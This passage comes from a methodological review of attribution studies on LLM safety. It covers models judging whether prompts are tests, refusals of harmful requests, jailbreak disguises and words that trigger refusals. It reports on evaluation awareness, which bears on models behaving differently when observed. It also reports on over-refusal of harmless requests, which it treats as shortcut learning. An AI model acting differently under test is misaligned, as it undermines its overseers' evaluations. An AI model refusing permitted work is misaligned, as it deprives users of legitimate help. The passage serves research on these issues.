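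Prompt length is a weaker explanation because both models received the same prompts, so their token counts differ only if they split the text differently. Length can affect how much credit the top 5% of tokens hold. If ten tokens share all the credit equally, the top 5% includes all ten in a prompt of 200 tokens but only five in a prompt of 100.

In the 300 prompts, format and context changed together, so neither the answers nor the heatmaps could show which one the model relied on. A better test of understanding would vary them separately, using the two-by-two design described earlier. For example, a parent might paste in a multiple-choice question from a child's homework, and a researcher might mention in a chatty message that she is checking how well the model handles probability. A model that matches formats would classify the homework question as a test, while a model that uses context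 would classify the researcher's message as one.

Planting a cue, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, could help check the attribution method. If both Phi-3 models learned to rely on the same cue and the larger model's scores were still more spread out, the difference would come from the method or the baseline.

The models' written reasoning gives Singh and Chaudhary's claim some support. When asked to explain their classifications of other prompts, Phi-3 Mini cited formatting or artificial-looking details in 90% of cases and Phi-3 Medium in 60%. Reasoning about a prompt's purpose rose from 2% in Mini to 19.5% in Medium, and recognition of a known benchmark rose from 2.5% to 17.5%. But most of Medium's reasons concerned the surface of the prompt, and a model can recognise a memorised benchmark without understanding the context. Singh and Chaudhary also acknowledge that written reasoning may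 not reflect what a model computed.

### What rewriting the prompts confirmed

Singh and Chaudhary collected high-scoring tokens and phrases into a dictionary and gave a language model phrases from it that favoured "Deployment". The language model then rewrote 200 prompts that the models under study had confidently classified as tests. Across six models, rewriting changed the answer to "Deployment" 48.2% of the time on average, from 39% for Llama-3 8B to 59.5% for Phi-3 Mini. Steering the models' activations away from the representation of a test changed 27% of answers, and combining the two methods changed 70.6%.

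The 48.2% confirms that the answers depended partly on how the prompts were written, but not that the models relied on the high-scoring tokens, because the editor changed much more than those tokens. Its instructions were to make the prompts sound like real messages, replace artificial names and remove any language that suggested a test. The editor might have done just as well without the dictionary. A control with random phrases, or with none, would show how much the attribution scores contributed.

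The flips also don't show whether the models matched patterns or understood context, because a model doing either should answer "Deployment" once a benchmark question reads like a message from a colleague. Rewriting flipped answers more often in the three smallest models (54% on average) than in the three largest (42.5%), as one would expect if small models rely more on format. But the pattern wasn't consistent, since the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, changed its answer slightly less often than Phi-3 Medium.

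These results also concern answers to a direct question, so they don't show whether a model would notice a test without being asked, or behave differently if it did.

### Alarming backgrounds and dangerous questions

Studies of harmful intent face a similar problem, because alarming words and dangerous requests usually occur together. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, using 600 requests that each paired an alarming or innocuous background sentence with a question that was either dangerous or harmless to answer.

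They applied gradient × input, which implies a baseline of zero, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and three fine-tuned versions of it. They attributed the first six tokens of each response and added up the scores for each sentence. The question had clearly more positive scores than the background only in the version trained to reason about the consequences of answering. In the other versions, the scores were more balanced or negative.

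The refusal rates partly agree with the heatmaps:

| Version of the model | Refusals: dangerous question, innocuous background | Refusals: harmless question, alarming background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 26.0% | 13.4 |
| Safety training without written reasoning | 85.2% | 68.8% | 16.4 |
| Safety training with general reasoning | 80.5% | 55.0% | 25.5 |
| Safety training with reasoning about consequences | 83.3% | 53.2% | 30.1 |

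The last column shows how much more a dangerous question increases refusals than an alarming background does. The difference is largest for the version trained on consequences, as its heatmap would suggest. The version trained on general reasoning comes close, even though its heatmap looked more like the original model's. With 150 requests of each kind, the gap between the two versions could be chance. Even the original model responded more to the question than to the background.

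The choice of output may explain some of this mismatch. A model trained to reason in writing probably starts with a remark about the request, while a model without that training starts with an answer or a refusal. The first six tokens then express different things, so the two models' heatmaps aren't directly comparable.

The background is also more than a proxy, because it can state the user's intent directly. For example, a man might write that he wants to frighten his ex-wife, then ask when her office closes. The question is harmless by itself. A model that shifted its attention to the question would be judging what an answer makes possible rather than what the user wants. Attribution scores for whole sentences can't show whether a model relied on the stated intent or on an alarming word in the same sentence.

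The models' activations contained more information than their answers suggested. Wu and colleagues trained a probe on requests whose two sentences were both alarming or both innocuous, then tested it on requests with one of each. In the middle layers, the probe separated dangerous from harmless questions almost perfectly. The two-step decomposition is meant to expose this gap between an estimate and its use. Wu and colleagues describe their attribution and probing results as limited to surface-level correlations.

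### Words that make a model say "Okay"

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with instruction-tuned models from the same families. They used integrated gradients to explain the first token of the response to harmful requests. They attributed the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Okay" in the instruction-tuned models, and "Okay" minus "Sorry" in the reasoning models. They don't state a baseline.

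| | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the first harmful word, requests eventually refused | 5.32 | 4.38 |
| Average rank of the first harmful word, requests answered | 5.63 | 3.72 |
| Top structural score divided by top harmful score, requests eventually refused | 1.87 | 3.28 |
| Top structural score divided by top harmful score, requests answered | 2.19 | 3.50 |

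Structural tokens are words such as "Write" and formatting such as line breaks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models detect harmful words early, but that the instruction to produce something overrides the danger.

The two kinds of model had opposite targets, which undermines this conclusion. Integrated gradients is linear, so swapping "Okay" and "Sorry" reverses the sign of every score. If the ranking uses signed scores, as the paper's description suggests, a harmful word near the top of the list pushed an instruction-tuned model towards refusing but a reasoning model towards going along with the request. Ranking by absolute size would avoid this reversal but wouldn't show which way the word pushed the model. Yang and colleagues could resolve the problem by using the same target for both kinds of model.

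"Okay" is also a poor sign of compliance, because the reasoning models start nearly every response, including refusals, with "Okay" or "Alright". The scores reflect this, with harmful words ranking slightly earlier for requests the models answered than for those they refused.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the start of a response affects its safety. Forcing the response to begin with "Safety" reduced the share of unsafe responses from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one. This is strong evidence that the first word matters, but the prompts stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test which prompt words the model relied on.

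The paper's data could be used for a better test. To locate attention heads involved in refusals, the researchers had a language model make harmful requests harmless with as few changes as possible, for example by replacing "firearms" with "tools" in a request about teaching children. Comparing the first-token scores within each pair would show how much the harmful word matters when the instruction stays the same.

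### Masking words, then reversing the intent

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, looked for words that trigger refusals in reasoning models. They took harmful requests the models had refused, replaced one token at a time with a neutral mask, and measured how much the probability of the same refusal changed:

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\Big(\log p(y_t \mid x^{\setminus i}) - \log p(y_t \mid x)\Big)\right|$$

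Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the refusal and $y_t$ is the refusal's token at position $t$. Each probability also depends on the model's written reasoning and the earlier part of the refusal. The method is occlusion with a mask as the baseline, and the scores are averaged over three prompt formats.

Because the score uses an absolute value, a word that makes a refusal more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely. A more serious limitation is that the model's written reasoning stays unchanged while the word is masked, so the score misses any effect the word had through the reasoning. If the reasoning already describes the request as dangerous, masking the word that led to this judgement may barely affect the refusal.

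Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o write new requests that kept the highest-scoring words but had a harmless purpose, such as academic study or defending a computer system. They added these requests, with helpful answers, to the safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with other ways of choosing the words:

| How they chose the words | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
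|---|---|---|
| No added requests | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| At random | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| By gradient | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| By attention | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| By masking | 28.0% | 85.9% |

Randomly chosen words achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction in unnecessary refusals, so much of the benefit came from training on harmless requests with vocabulary from harmful ones. Masking did better than random choice on both measures, which suggests that its scores contain useful information. Its lead over attention is less certain. The rates on the three test sets of harmless requests are all whole percentages, which suggests that each set has about 100 requests. If so, the standard error of the 4.7-point difference would be nearly 4 points.

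The paper describes the high-scoring words as candidates for shortcuts, and masking harmful requests cannot show more than that. The words may be real cues to the user's intent in those requests. They are shortcuts only if the model also refuses harmless requests because of them. The new requests could be used to test this directly, before any training on them, by checking whether the model refuses those built around high-scoring words more often than those built around random ones.

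### Token scores without an intervention

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a harmful-text detector that averages a language model's activations over all the tokens of a text and passes the result to a small neural network. On one language model, SIREN reached an average F1 of 86.7, compared with 83.4 for a safety model built on the same language model.

To score individual tokens, they skip the averaging and apply the network to each token's activations. They argue that this works because the score for a text is in effect an average of signals from its tokens. However, the small network isn't linear, so a text can look harmful even when each of its tokens looks harmless. Suppose the network computes $\min(a, b)$, where $a$ indicates a payment request and $b$ a change of bank. A token with signals $(1, 0)$ scores 0, and so does a token with $(0, 1)$,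 but their average, $(½, ½)$, scores ½.

SIREN's token scores aren't attributions in the usual sense either, because SIREN uses no baseline and removes nothing. The scores measure how harmful the activations look at each position. Those activations also contain information about earlier words, so a full stop after a threat could get a high score.

The evidence for the token scores is a word cloud of the 250 safest and 250 most harmful tokens across the test data. It can show which words SIREN associates with harm, but not whether a word affected its decision about a particular request.

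SIREN was also better than a specialised detector at recognising when a model's written reasoning had become harmful, judged against passages that people had marked as harmful. But that test used running averages of the activations, not activations at single tokens. It also included only harmful reasoning, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) attributed the activity of attention heads to the words of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. In the heads they singled out, most of the departure from normal activity came from the disguise and little from the request itself. This is partly because they had selected heads whose activity changed when the disguise was added. A disguise can still be a cue to intent, because honest users seldom need one, but it doesn't show what the user wants to do.

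### Cues to intent or words that accompany it

As with "rope" in the Persian tweet, a high score for "bomb" doesn't show whether the model inferred an intent to harm. The studies differ in how far they tested the words or sentences that their scores highlighted:

| What the scores describe | Test beyond the heatmap | Did it change the highlighted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3's answer that a prompt is a test | Rewriting whole prompts | Yes, along with much else |
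| The opening of Qwen2.5's response | Refusal rates on requests with different backgrounds and questions | Yes, but only as whole sentences |
| Reasoning models' preference for "Okay" | Forcing the first word of the response | No |
| The probability of a refusal when a word is masked | Training on harmless requests that keep the word | It kept the words and changed the intent |
| SIREN's score for a token | None for single tokens | No |

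The masking study comes closest to answering the question because it keeps the words, reverses the intent and includes random words as a control. Before the new requests were added, the safety-trained model refused almost half of the harmless test requests, many of which contained sensitive words. This is good evidence that the model reacted to words that merely accompany harmful intent. But the evidence comes from the model's refusals and doesn't depend on attribution scores.

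None of these studies shows that its scores can separate a cue from a proxy. To show that, a researcher would need to compare requests that use the same word with harmful and harmless intent, such as the earlier questions about killing a brother and killing a Python process, and check whether the word's score changes when the model's decision does.
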